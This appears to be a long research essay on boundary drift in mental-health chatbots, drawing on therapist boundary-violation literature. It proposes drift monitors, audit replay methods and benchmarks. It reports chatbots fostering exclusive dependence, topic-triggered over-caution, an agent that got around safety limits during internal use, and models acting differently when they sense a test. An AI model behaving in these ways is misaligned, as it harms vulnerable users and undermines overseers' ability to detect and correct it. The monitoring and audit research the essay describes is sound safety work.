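Gemini 3.7 Flash kept to the rule about referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked about safety but dropped the referral almost at once, though it usually came back to it later. Suicide prevention courses teach laypeople to ask why a person doesn't want help, but almost none of the chatbots' replies did this.

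Chatbots that dropped the referral sooner also presented themselves more often as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). This looks like the start of an exclusive relationship, though a chatbot can present itself as a source of support without claiming to be the only one. The correlation is also based on only 17 chatbots, several of them closely related.

None of this work measured whether refusals worsen people's health or make them less likely to seek help. Tang and colleagues recorded how people felt, and Nepal and colleagues had no real users in their study. Over-caution clearly hurts some people, but we don't know how many or how badly.

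### Which chatbot limits should never move

A limit should be fixed if crossing it could do grave harm and hardly anyone has a good reason to ask the chatbot to cross it. The case is stronger when the chatbot can't check a user's reason. By that test, a few limits should stay the same however long the conversation runs.

| A chatbot should never | It can still |
|---|---|
| Encourage suicide, self-harm or violence | Ask about such thoughts directly and talk about them |
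| Agree to be someone's only support, or to help hide a danger | Stay in the conversation and listen |
| Confirm a delusion as fact | Acknowledge how frightening it is |
| Seriously claim to be human or a licensed professional | Explain medical information, or play a doctor in a story |
| Engage in sexual role-play with a child | Answer a teenager's questions about sexual health |

Users can't be left to set these limits themselves. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found that users were unsure what role-play was acceptable, and it reached a similar conclusion about sexual content and vulnerable people.

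Each limit in the table forbids an act but still allows discussion of the subject. Many complaints about over-caution come from safeguards that react to a subject, such as alcohol or depression, regardless of what the user asks for. The Minnesota regulation had much the same flaw. A narrow limit is also easier to keep fixed, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to argue with it.

A chatbot can keep the same limit but refuse in different ways. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for companion chatbots, gives its lowest score for boundaries both to replies that foster dependence and to cold replies like "I'm just an AI". It gives the top score to a chatbot that keeps the boundary warmly.

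Most other limits should depend on context, including those on reassurance, endearments, medical detail, how long to stay with a painful memory and how often to repeat a referral. Nepal and colleagues think dropping a referral after one refusal is hard to justify, but they don't know how much persistence is right.

A chatbot should still have less freedom than a therapist within these flexible limits, because it may not get the chance to correct a mistake. Gutheil and Gabbard describe a therapist who blurted out at the end of a session that her own mother was very ill. The patient left looking worried. When the therapist brought it up at their next appointment, he told her that his mother had always confided her problems to him, which proved useful in the therapy. A chatbot user may never return to the conversation, and if they start a new one, the chatbot may have no record of the mistake.

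## How can drift be noticed while it is happening?

A chatbot often can't repair a mistake later, so the drift has to be noticed during the conversation. Therapists learn to watch for it in themselves. Developers and researchers have begun to build external monitors that follow a chatbot's conversations.

### What therapists learn to watch for

Koocher and Keith-Spiegel, in *Confronting Risky Temptations in Professional Practice*, list 60 "red flags" in ten groups. Some are things a therapist does, such as moving a client to the last appointment of the day so that a personal conversation can follow. Many are feelings, such as jealousy of a client's other relationships or dread that the client will leave. Others are excuses, such as "This time it's different". Koocher and Keith-Spiegel stress that many red flags are normal reactions, and that noticing one is a reason to think carefully about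 the next step. Kroll's objection applies too, since nobody knows how many therapists who do no harm notice several of these red flags in themselves every year.

Gabbard offers a shorter test in Psychiatric Times' *Prevention of Boundary Violations* (2008). Therapists should be able to tell a consultant, a colleague who reviews their cases, about anything they do with a patient. If they feel they can't, they have already begun to drift, and they should bring up whatever they want to hide. In the invented therapy case, the therapist could easily have mentioned the first long session to a colleague, but not the calls that the client had to keep secret.

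The test only works if therapists talk. *Sexual Boundary Violations by Health Professionals* (Halter, Brown and Stone, 2007) describes a survey of trainee psychologists in which only half of those who had felt attracted to a client had discussed it with their supervisor.

Glass (2003), in *The Gray Areas of Boundary Crossings and Violations*, uses "gray areas" for cases between a harmless crossing and a plain violation. He worried that clinicians and licensing boards had come to judge boundaries in black and white, which exposed therapists to ruinous second-guessing and could make them rigid. Marshall, Myers and Teston (2008), in *Psychiatrist/patient boundaries*, treat the gray areas as a warning that a violation may be near.

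An invented case in *Boundary violation and sexual exploitation in psychiatry and psychotherapy* (2003) shows how this could help. A widow who can't drive keeps arriving late, so her therapist extends the sessions. She starts making long calls to him between appointments. He tells her that his church supported him when his own wife died, and encourages her to meet him there after a service. The extra time has a practical reason, but by the time he mentions the church he is well into a grey area. He can ask a colleague for advice without first deciding whether he has harmed her.

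The Exploitation Index puts such signs into a questionnaire. Richard Epstein and Robert Simon published it in 1990 as an "early warning indicator" (Gray, 1992, *Bulletin of the Menninger Clinic. LIV, 1990*). Schoener describes it as a tool for clinicians to evaluate how well they keep their own boundaries. Koocher and Keith-Spiegel adapted their red flags partly from the same article, so some of the index's questions probably resemble them.

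A questionnaire like this may prompt an honest therapist to change course. To find out whether a high score gives early warning, researchers would have to collect scores first and then see who commits a violation. Edward Dickeson's 2019 thesis, *Boundary Violations: Character & Contexts*, describes a study that did this with a general personality test, following trainee psychiatrists for 17 years. Two of them lost their licences for sexual violations, and both had scored high at the start on traits such as psychopathic deviancy. Two people are too few to support a prediction, and these traits fit a predator better than someone who drifts.

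Dickeson also compared 100 healthcare providers facing discipline for sexual violations with 87 male psychologists and found similar profiles. The violators averaged 3.22 on self-sacrifice and the psychologists 2.91, so a randomly chosen violator would outscore a randomly chosen psychologist only about 58 per cent of the time. Warning signs therefore have to come from what happens with a particular patient.

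### Why a drifting therapist is a poor judge

In a 1987 survey that Halter and colleagues review, 84 psychiatrists admitted sexual contact with patients. Of these, 19 per cent said such contact could sometimes benefit a patient, compared with 1 per cent of the other psychiatrists. Halter and colleagues read this as rationalisation after the fact. Some of the 84 may have believed it beforehand, but in either case they would not have noticed the problem by relying on their own judgement.

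Most of the 84 still conceded that the contact was inappropriate, so knowing the rule had not been enough to stop them. When Koocher and Keith-Spiegel served on ethics committees, they likewise found that most of the violators they dealt with knew better. One of those violators chaired a state psychological association's ethics committee.

A drifting therapist also compares each step with the one before, as Susan Rowan did when she went from buying groceries to paying rent. A consultant who has known a therapist for some time can compare the latest step with how that therapist used to work. But Gabbard warns that therapists can undermine this check too, by choosing a friend as consultant who won't challenge them or by leaving things out. One therapist who was regularly having sex with a patient told his consultant only about "struggles with countertransference", meaning his feelings about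 the patient. Such therapists often behave properly with their other patients, so a review of those cases would find nothing wrong.

Asking a chatbot whether its own replies are still appropriate has a similar weakness, because it answers after reading a conversation full of its earlier concessions. A separate judge model can read the whole transcript and doesn't have to continue the conversation. However, a judge built from the same model might share the chatbot's blind spots and fail to object.

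### What a transcript can show

Several of these signs have a visible counterpart in a chatbot's replies, though a therapist's daydreams about a client wouldn't appear in a transcript. The last column gives a harmless reply that a crude detector might mistake for drift.

| Sign in a therapist | Sign in a chatbot's replies | Harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasies of rescuing the client | Promising an outcome it can't know, such as a clear biopsy | Saying that many biopsies turn out fine |
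| Belief that nobody else can help | Agreeing to be the user's only confidant | Keeping a user company until a friend arrives |
| Something the therapist couldn't tell a colleague | Agreeing to help hide a danger from family or a doctor | Helping to plan a surprise party |
| Jealousy of the client's other relationships | Discouraging the user from seeing friends or a therapist | Supporting a user who wants to leave a violent partner |
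| "Just this one time" | Granting a request because it granted the last one | Keeping to a format the user chose earlier |

A checker that reviews one reply at a time can catch an outright promise, but it will often miss the last sign in the table, because a reply such as "Of course, same as last night" is hard to interpret without last night's conversation.

Checking single replies is still useful. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score each reply together with only the user message before it. The average of these scores closely tracked the scores for whole conversations. But the paper acknowledges that this method can't show how earlier messages change the meaning of a reply. "I'm always here for you" is usually a kind thing to say, but it is worrying if the user has just cancelled dinner with her sister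 to keep chatting.

An average also ignores order. Scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2 have the same average as 2, 1, 0 and 0, though the first conversation is getting worse and the second is recovering. Having the judge reread the whole conversation at each turn would help with both problems, but over 50 turns it would read 1,275 exchanges instead of 50.

### Adding up small signs

A cheaper method is to score each turn and keep a running total. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, and E. S. Page published it in 1954. If *x* is the score at turn *t*, *k* is a fixed allowance and *G* is the total, then

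G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + x_t − k)

and the alarm sounds when *G* reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose a judge model gives each reply a score from 0 (no sign of drift) to 3 (a serious breach), the allowance is 0.5 and the threshold is 3.

| Turn | Score | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0.5, raised to the floor | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.0 |
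| 4 | 1 | 1.0 + 1 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 + 1 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.0 + 2 − 0.5 | 3.5 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off at turn 6, although no reply scored 3. A detector that required a score of 3 would not have gone off.

The floor of zero stops a long, harmless opening from offsetting later drift. Without it, 40 clean turns would leave the total at −20, and the chatbot could then score 1 on every turn without setting off the alarm until the 46th. This is a realistic worry because the simulated patients in the *Slow Drift* tests spent their first six turns building rapport.

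The allowance sets how much minor trouble the monitor tolerates. The next table compares four allowances on the drifting conversation above and on a harmless one in which every third reply scores 1 and the rest score 0.

| Allowance | Alarm in the drifting conversation | Alarm in the harmless conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Turn 4 | Turn 9 |
| 0.25 | Turn 5 | Turn 30 |
| 0.5 | Turn 6 | Never |
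| 1 | None by turn 6 | Never |

With no allowance, the monitor responds fastest, but any conversation with an occasional mild sign will eventually set it off. An allowance of 1 avoids these false alarms but also misses the drift. The best allowance lies between the average score in ordinary conversations and the average in drifting ones, so a developer needs to measure both. Raising the threshold also reduces false alarms but delays the warning.

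A running total can also fall too easily. After turn 5 in the example, four clean replies about dinner recipes would bring the total from 2 back to zero, even if the chatbot had earlier promised to keep a secret and that promise still stood. A monitor could avoid this by counting such a commitment at every turn until the chatbot withdraws it.

*Do You Feel Comfortable?* (2025) proposes tracking emotional escalation by measuring both whether the chatbot's reply points in a risky direction and how strong the risk is. The second measure can flag a conversation that has stopped getting worse but remains at a dangerous level.

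### How much warning detectors give

In *SafeDream*, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a detector on conversations in which a user gradually steers a model towards harmful help. The detector calculates a risk score at each turn from the internal activity of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and keeps a running total. When the total is high but still below the alarm threshold, the detector simulates a few harmful and harmless continuations. It raises an alarm early if the two kinds would lead to very different levels of risk. A similar total could use readings along the Assistant Axis.

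Yan and colleagues measured how many turns before the first harmful reply each method raised an alarm. A negative number means the alarm came after that reply. The ranges cover three sets of test conversations.

| Method | Turns of warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors that judge each turn alone | −0.89 to −0.07 | 11.5–23.8% |
| Three methods that retrain the model itself | 0.23 to 0.55 | 4.2–9.4% |
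| SafeDream | 1.06 to 1.20 | 6.6–8.0% |

One turn of warning is enough to change the next reply, but not to bring in a person. Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system and found that most of the early warning came from the simulated continuations, while the running total mainly reduced false alarms. The harmless test conversations covered the same topics as the harmful ones, so the detector couldn't succeed by recognising a dangerous subject alone. But it was trained on data from deliberate attacks, and conversations with a lonely user who wants company may look quite different.

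A false alarm rate of 8 per cent is also high for everyday use. Suppose 10 in 10,000 conversations drift seriously and the detector catches 9 of them. It would also flag about 800 harmless conversations, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be right. Such an alarm could prompt a closer automatic check, but it would be a poor reason to lock someone's account.

A detector's false alarm rate can be much higher per conversation than per turn. If it wrongly flags 1 per cent of turns at random, it will flag about 40 per cent of harmless 50-turn conversations at least once. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) therefore counts false alarms by conversation, and also measures time to detection. It reports that the risky and safe conversations in one of its own evaluations differed in length, so a detector could have scored well partly by responding to length. To avoid this,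 its new benchmark varies conversation length, the point where trouble starts and how fast risk builds, independently of whether the conversation is risky.

Şenol ran the strictest test, although it measured reasoning rather than boundary erosion. In 100-turn conversations, models had to track something that kept changing, such as warehouse stock, while the questions stayed equally difficult. Accuracy fell from about 60 to 10 per cent within twenty turns. Şenol then applied five kinds of detector, with a limit on false alarms, to see whether standard measures of reply quality could have given warning. No measure gave reliable warning across models, and the detectors could find only very large drops within a single 100-turn conversation.

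The replies stayed fairly coherent while the answers went wrong, and for GPT-4o-mini, successive samples of the same reply became more alike. A chatbot that has become someone's only confidant might look just as steady. Yan and colleagues' detector probably did better because it was trained on labelled examples of the failure it was meant to detect, whereas Şenol's measures were general. A monitor for boundary drift would likewise need labelled examples of it.

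### What OpenAI has put into use

In May 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" for ChatGPT. These are short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can consider them in a later conversation. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI also changed its policies and training so that ChatGPT would make better use of warning signs within a conversation.

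In tests built from difficult cases, safe replies in long single conversations improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these figures are hard to judge. A 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 20 to 30 per cent, with most replies still unsafe, or from 60 to 90 per cent. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred, which is some reassurance that the notes don't make ChatGPT overcautious.

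Safety summaries record danger in what the user has said, but a monitor also has to record the chatbot's conduct to catch drift. A note that a user mentioned suicide last week could help ChatGPT answer an ambiguous question today. It would not necessarily reveal that ChatGPT had since promised to be her only confidant.

OpenAI's system for long-running agents monitors the model's conduct. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and took unwanted actions during internal use. OpenAI paused access and concluded that approving each action separately was no longer enough, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve.

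The new monitor reviews everything the model has done so far in a task for signs that it is getting around a safety limit or the user's instructions. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI tested it by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low-severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, and the model did not always repeat its original behaviour in the reruns. The first version interrupted people too often, so OpenAI has been tuning it to cut needless pauses.

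In this arrangement, the person who receives the alert has good reason to want the problem fixed. An engineer whose agent has overstepped will probably stop it. But a user who has asked a chatbot to be her only confidant may click to continue, because she wants what triggered the alert. In therapy, the consultant is useful partly because they are outside the relationship, so some alerts about a chatbot may need to go to someone other than the user.

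### The cost to privacy

Gabbard accepts that nobody can ever monitor therapy completely. Patients have to be able to speak openly without fearing consequences elsewhere in their lives, and he thinks this need for privacy makes some violations unavoidable. A chatbot company can read every word of a conversation. If users come to expect that, some will say less about their distress, and monitoring would then miss the people who most need to be noticed.

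Scoring a conversation as it happens adds little to the data the company already holds. Keeping a record of someone's distress for use a month later is a much bigger step. This helps because many users start new chats, and a monitor that starts over each time can't detect a pattern across them. But the record could be wrong. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI's summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a summary recorded a novelist's plot as a real plan, ChatGPT could respond more warily to that person's later questions, and the novelist might never learn why.

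OpenAI says it keeps the summaries only for a limited time, without giving a number of days, and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. A company could track drift while storing even less, since the running total is a single number and a short list of the chatbot's promises need not include anything the user confided. But nobody could check the number for mistakes on its own, so a user who wanted to challenge it would need the company to have kept some of the conversation.

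## How can finished conversations and new models be audited for drift?

An auditor of a finished conversation can read the whole transcript more than once and rerun parts of it, while a live monitor has to judge the conversation before it ends.

### How outsiders check therapy

Supervisors usually learn about a session from the therapist's own account and case notes. Recordings show that these accounts are often wrong, even when the therapist is honest. *Measurement training and feedback system for implementation of evidence-based treatment*, a plan for a trial of therapist training, reports that earlier studies found weak to modest agreement between therapists and observers on how closely the therapists had followed a treatment.

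*Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy* compared therapists' ratings of their own family therapy sessions with observers' ratings. Therapists overestimated how much they used the method when they saw one person alone, but their overall ratings matched the observers' when they saw family members together. Across all sessions, they overestimated their use of three techniques and underestimated two others, so an overall rating can be accurate only because errors on individual techniques cancel out.

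Clients are also unreliable observers. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, patients rated their therapists' adherence to the treatment at an average of 3.37 per item. Therapists rated themselves at 2.70, and observers, who heard only one session, rated them at 2.13. Patients and therapists agreed no better than chance. A company that audits its chatbot through users' thumbs-up ratings should expect a similar problem.

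Much of this research concerns "therapist drift". *A guide for self-help guides* explains that this is the psychologist Glenn Waller's term for failing to deliver the best available treatment despite having the tools. Therapist drift differs from boundary erosion because a therapist who always skips the exercises that frighten clients has drifted from the treatment without crossing a boundary, and may not have changed over time.

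Researchers can measure this kind of drift session by session. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders*, a study of people who had been violent towards a partner, found high drift in 40.3 per cent of sessions. In an analysis of only 39 people, drift predicted the clients' substance use but not their violence. However, departures from a manual are not always bad. *Challenging rigidity in Anorexia (treatment, training and supervision)* suggests that applying a manual too strictly may make treatment fail.

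The method used to score therapy sessions is also useful for chatbots. *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods* describes a plan to record three sessions per therapist and have trained raters score them against a list of techniques. The plan also included ongoing checks of the raters' agreement, because raters' standards can drift.

Supervision seems to change how therapists work. *A Comparison Between Clinical Guidelines and Real-World Treatment Data* cites earlier research finding that workshops often fail to change practice or improve results without follow-up supervision. This evidence is about technique and does not show that supervision prevents boundary violations, which therapists have much more reason to leave out when they describe their work to a supervisor.

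### Running the late request again

A chatbot conversation leaves a complete transcript, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. An auditor could start with 200 randomly chosen conversations of at least 40 turns, and take from each one reply in the first ten turns and one after turn 30. Both replies should come from the same conversation because people who talk for 40 turns may differ from people who leave after five. The conversations should be chosen at random because those picked for their bad replies tend to look better when rerun, whatever the auditor changes.

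Two people then judge each reply. One sees only the reply and the user's message before it, and the other reads the whole conversation up to that point. They should swap roles halfway through, so that one strict reader doesn't distort the comparison.

Suppose that both readers object to 10 of 200 late replies, only the reader with the history objects to another 24, and only the reader without it objects to another 8. The 24 are replies such as "Of course, same as last night". The 8 may be replies that earlier messages justify, such as a frightening line in a story the user asked for. Some of the 8 could also be real breaches that the reader with the history had got used to, if people are as bad at noticing gradual change as some experiments suggest.

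The readers can find late breaches but can't tell what caused them. To find the cause, the auditor sends the late request to the chatbot again in three ways: after the original history, after a copy edited to remove the chatbot's concessions, and with no history. The wording must be the same each time and make sense on its own. In the biopsy case, the user could ask the chatbot to be the only one she confides in, instead of her sister or doctor. In the edited history, the chatbot would comfort her without promising a good result.

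Here are invented results for four chatbots, with 200 replays of each version. The numbers show how often the chatbot agreed to the request.

| Chatbot | Original history | Concessions removed | Cold | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (45%) | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) | Concessions and the rest of the history both weaken the limit |
| B | 90 (45%) | 88 (44%) | 90 (45%) | The limit was weak from the start |
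| C | 90 (45%) | 86 (43%) | 30 (15%) | Something other than the concessions weakens it |
| D | 20 (10%) | 24 (12%) | 60 (30%) | The history makes the chatbot stricter |

Removing the concessions lowers chatbot A's rate by 20 points, which is their estimated effect. The 10 points between the edited history and the cold request come from everything else in the conversation, such as its length or the user's distress. The remaining 15 per cent is the cold rate, which is not erosion.

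If we treat the replays as independent, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 11 to 29 points for the concessions and from about 2 to 18 points for the rest of the history. The auditor could be confident that the concessions matter, but not about how much the rest of the history matters.

Chatbots A, B and C would look identical in a test that used only the original history, although they need different remedies. Chatbot B needs training on the request itself, and shorter conversations would not help.

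Editing the history is the hardest part. If the user thanked the chatbot for its promise, the auditor has to change that message too. Replacing the promise with a firm refusal may make later refusals more likely, so the comparison would mix the effect of removing the promise with the effect of adding a refusal. A reply that neither grants nor refuses the request is safer. The auditor should also choose requests that deserve the same answer whatever came before.

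*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* provides the nearest precedent. The study took about 500 simulated conversations and, in each, replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour with a safer one. Both the original and edited versions then continued. Later replies in the edited version scored about 0.4 points lower on average, and the gap did not clearly narrow over five turns. This suggests that one bad reply has a small but lasting effect. However, the simulated user also wrote new messages in each version, so differences in those messages may have caused part of the effect. The replay rules this out by sending a fixed request at the end.

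### How to report the results

A breach rate is hard to interpret unless the auditor defines what counts as one failure. *SAFE-Teen* reports an overall failure rate of 43.3 per cent for chatbots with no instructions about teenagers. But it counts a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if the chatbot fails in any version of that scenario, and scenarios had about nine versions on average. The failure rate was only 19.9 per cent in versions where the teenager accepted help, and 23.7 per cent in versions where the teenager declined it.

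Time-to-breach is just as easy to misread. Suppose one chatbot breaches in 10 of 100 conversations, at turn 4 on average, and another breaches in 90 of 100, at turn 9 on average. The second looks better only because the average leaves out conversations without a breach, which a survival curve includes. The auditor should also report how long the conversations without a breach lasted, because one that the user abandoned at turn 3 gives no evidence of how the chatbot would behave at turn 30.

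Audits should report severity separately from an overall rating. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge model checked every reply over 20 turns. If the user was at risk throughout, a chatbot that recognised the risk in the first 12 replies and missed it in the last 8 would still get the top overall rating, because the threshold is 60 per cent, unless a missed turn was about planning or attempting suicide. An audit for drift should therefore report the worst reply, the state of the conversation at the end, and whether the chatbot corrected itself.

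Results on individual tasks also vary between runs. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran the same simulated chat tasks three times with two GPT-6 models. Overall scores varied by at most 2 points, but agreement on individual tasks was only about 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's breach rate can therefore be stable even when nobody can predict which conversations will go wrong.

Scoring ten replays of one conversation gives less evidence than scoring ten separate conversations, so the auditor should calculate uncertainty by resampling whole conversations. Even if an audit finds no breaches in 100 independent conversations, the true rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

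### What existing tests measure

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. It uses 100 invented users, ten of them at no risk. A language model plays each user twice, for up to 30 turns. A judge model then answers up to 35 short questions about each conversation. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, was supportive and kept to the limits of an AI. Encouraging someone to rely on the chatbot instead of people counts as potentially very harmful. Testing one company's chatbot costs about $220.

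VERA-MH can't show when a chatbot began to fail, because its judge rates each conversation as a whole. The conversations are also fairly short, at about 10 to 13 chatbot replies each based on the published message counts, partly because many simulated users gave up in apparent frustration.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026) tested an earlier version on 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The judge rated half of the conversations potentially very harmful because the chatbot never properly checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe.

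Companies can also use the test to score their own chatbots. Spring Health, which employs most of the VERA-MH team, did this with its own system. Its chief product officer, Gijo Mathew, reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the system first scored 76 out of 100, then 82 after changes guided by the results. The changes may well have helped users, but Belli and colleagues themselves warn that developers could tune a chatbot to the test's fixed set of invented users.

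*MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of therapy more broadly. It had 12 models act as therapists and scored them from 1 to 6 on five scales, one of which covers professional boundaries and conduct. Every model averaged below 4, with Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 3.83. Scores fell considerably when conversations grew from 20 messages to 40, or from about 10 chatbot replies to 20. The drop could be due to drift, or just to the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation.

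In the more recent *SAFE-Teen* results, telling the chatbots about the user's age and instructing them to avoid emotional dependence cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. With these instructions, rates ranged from 7.5 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6 per cent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Failures on emotional dependence fell from 54 to 15 per cent, but the chatbots still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52 per cent of the time. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes another test, designed by clinicians, in which models likewise handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases.

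Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a general tool for auditing models. An auditor model plays the user, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and helping with harmful requests. The auditor can also supply text for the chatbot's replies or rewind the conversation, so researchers could adapt Petri for the replay test.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each model through 181 scenarios with two auditors and three judges. Each model's 1,086 scores came from only 362 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best among the models available that January. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

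### How far to trust the judge models

Clinicians often disagree with each other, which weakens the usual defence of judge models, that they agree with clinicians. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies, and their ratings agreed poorly. The table compares their agreement with the agreement found in the tests of judge models. Each row uses a different statistic, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

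| Study | Clinicians with each other | Judge model with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Pombal and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | 0.09 to 0.30 | Not tested |

In the three studies that tested a judge, it agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy where the clinicians hardly agreed. The 0.81 is also for agreement with the clinicians' majority view, which is steadier than any one clinician's. When Bentley and colleagues treated the judge as one more rater, overall agreement was 0.76.

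The high agreement on VERA-MH is probably due in large part to training and narrow questions. It shows that clinicians and models can apply its rules consistently, but not that the rules are right. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* argues that its psychiatrists disagreed on principle about what makes a good reply, which better training would not fix.

Overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested missed 15 to 23 per cent of clinicians' ratings of "potentially very harmful". In *SAFE-Teen*, the judge matched the clinicians' majority decision 91 per cent of the time, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. For the replies themselves, agreement was 0.66 across only 58 cases.

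When measuring drift, the judge's worst error would be one that changes with the length of the conversation. A judge that became stricter as the transcript grew would report erosion where there was none, and one that became more lenient would hide it. Clinicians should therefore check the judge's scores on equal numbers of early and late replies. The judge should also be a different model from the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, four models rated their own replies as less concerning than other judges did.

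### Simulated users and models that notice the test

Psychologists who reviewed MindEval found that its simulated patients shared very openly and accepted every suggestion. Real users who push back may put much more pressure on a boundary. In Bentley and colleagues' study, clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic as people with mental health problems, but their writing less so. These simulated users were meant to vary in how openly they discussed suicidal thoughts, but the clinicians' ratings matched the intended level only 36.5 per cent of the time.

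A simulated user can also drift out of character. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which each line was consistent with the one before, but the simulated users still drifted from their original characters, especially when those characters had mental health problems. If a guarded patient becomes trusting by turn 20, a late breach may be due more to the simulation than to the chatbot. Replaying real conversations avoids this problem, if the users have consented.

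Some models also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic and had a classifier send implausible messages back for rewriting. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models said they were being tested. A model can also suspect a test without saying so, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduce this unspoken suspicion.

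In later work on coding tasks, Anthropic asked a judge model to pick the more realistic of two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use. The judge picked the audit 4.6 per cent of the time. After the auditor got access to real system prompts, tools and code, the rate rose to 32.8 per cent, still well short of the 50 per cent expected if the judge couldn't tell them apart.

An edited history may read less naturally than the original, which could distort the replay test as well by making the model more likely to treat the conversation as a test. The auditor should count how often the model's reasoning mentions a test in each version. If it mentions one more often after the edited history, the model may be refusing because the conversation looks like a test, in which case the audit would overestimate the effect of the concessions.

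## What prevents drift, and what repairs it?

Clinicians have tried to prevent drift for decades, mostly by teaching therapists about boundaries and having them consult colleagues. Developers can also retrain a chatbot, adjust its internal state, or interrupt a conversation.

### Limits, consultation and education in therapy

The simplest precaution is for therapists to explain exactly how they work before treatment begins. Pope and Keith-Spiegel (2008), in *A practical approach to boundaries in psychotherapy*, advise doing this as part of getting the client's consent. Gabbard mentions in his 2008 Psychiatric Times article that some therapists also leave leaflets about professional boundaries in the waiting room. A client who knows that her therapist doesn't normally take calls at night can recognise the first call as an exception and ask about it.

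Pope and Keith-Spiegel accept that a nonsexual boundary crossing can enrich therapy, so they offer nine steps for deciding whether to make one. Among other things, the therapist imagines the best and worst outcomes of both crossing the boundary and keeping to it, checks the research and the ethics code, and asks a colleague who will be honest. A therapist who feels uneasy stops to work out why. Before a planned crossing, the therapist gets the client's consent and writes down why it should help.

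They also describe common reasoning errors. One is treating each crossing as an isolated event, which is how a careful person misses drift. The therapist in the invented case could have asked every night whether taking that call would help, and answered yes every time.

Another nine steps apply when a crossing has gone badly. The therapist keeps watching for effects, listens without becoming defensive, tries to see what happened from the client's side, consults a colleague, keeps honest records and considers apologising. This is sensible professional advice, but it does not come from a trial.

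Gabbard puts more trust in consultation, and wants therapists to seek it regularly, before anything goes wrong. Some meet as a group and take turns presenting cases. Others pair up with one colleague, or telephone someone in another city who is unlikely to recognise the patient. Consultation can also help between meetings, because therapists start to imagine the consultant's reaction while they are with a patient. Therapists who go without it have plausible reasons, such as the expense, the time, and the belief that no outsider could understand the patient. Gabbard suspects that many of these excuses come from the therapist's wish to have the patient to themselves.

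By 2016, Gabbard had lost much of his faith in teaching as a way to prevent serious boundary violations. According to Psychiatric News' *Clinicians Need to Be Sensitive to Patient-Doctor Boundaries, Says Gabbard* (2016), he thought he had been naive thirty years earlier to hope that clinicians who learned about early breaks in the frame would avoid such violations. Some of the offenders he saw were respected clinicians with no history of ethics problems. They knew the rules but persuaded themselves that their case was different. Some argued that sex was the only way to prevent a suicide, and others that they had earned one small lapse after an ethical career.

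He mostly sees the therapists for whom education didn't work, so his disappointment doesn't prove that it fails. If 2 per cent of therapists commit a serious violation and a course halves that rate, a trial would need about 2,300 therapists in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to follow the therapists for years and find the violations that nobody reports.

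Rehabilitation is hard to evaluate because so few therapists go through it. If 50 therapists returned to practice after retraining and none reoffended, the true rate of reoffending could still be about 6 per cent.

A chatbot developer can test a remedy much faster, by putting the old and new versions of a model through the same conversations.

### Training on long conversations

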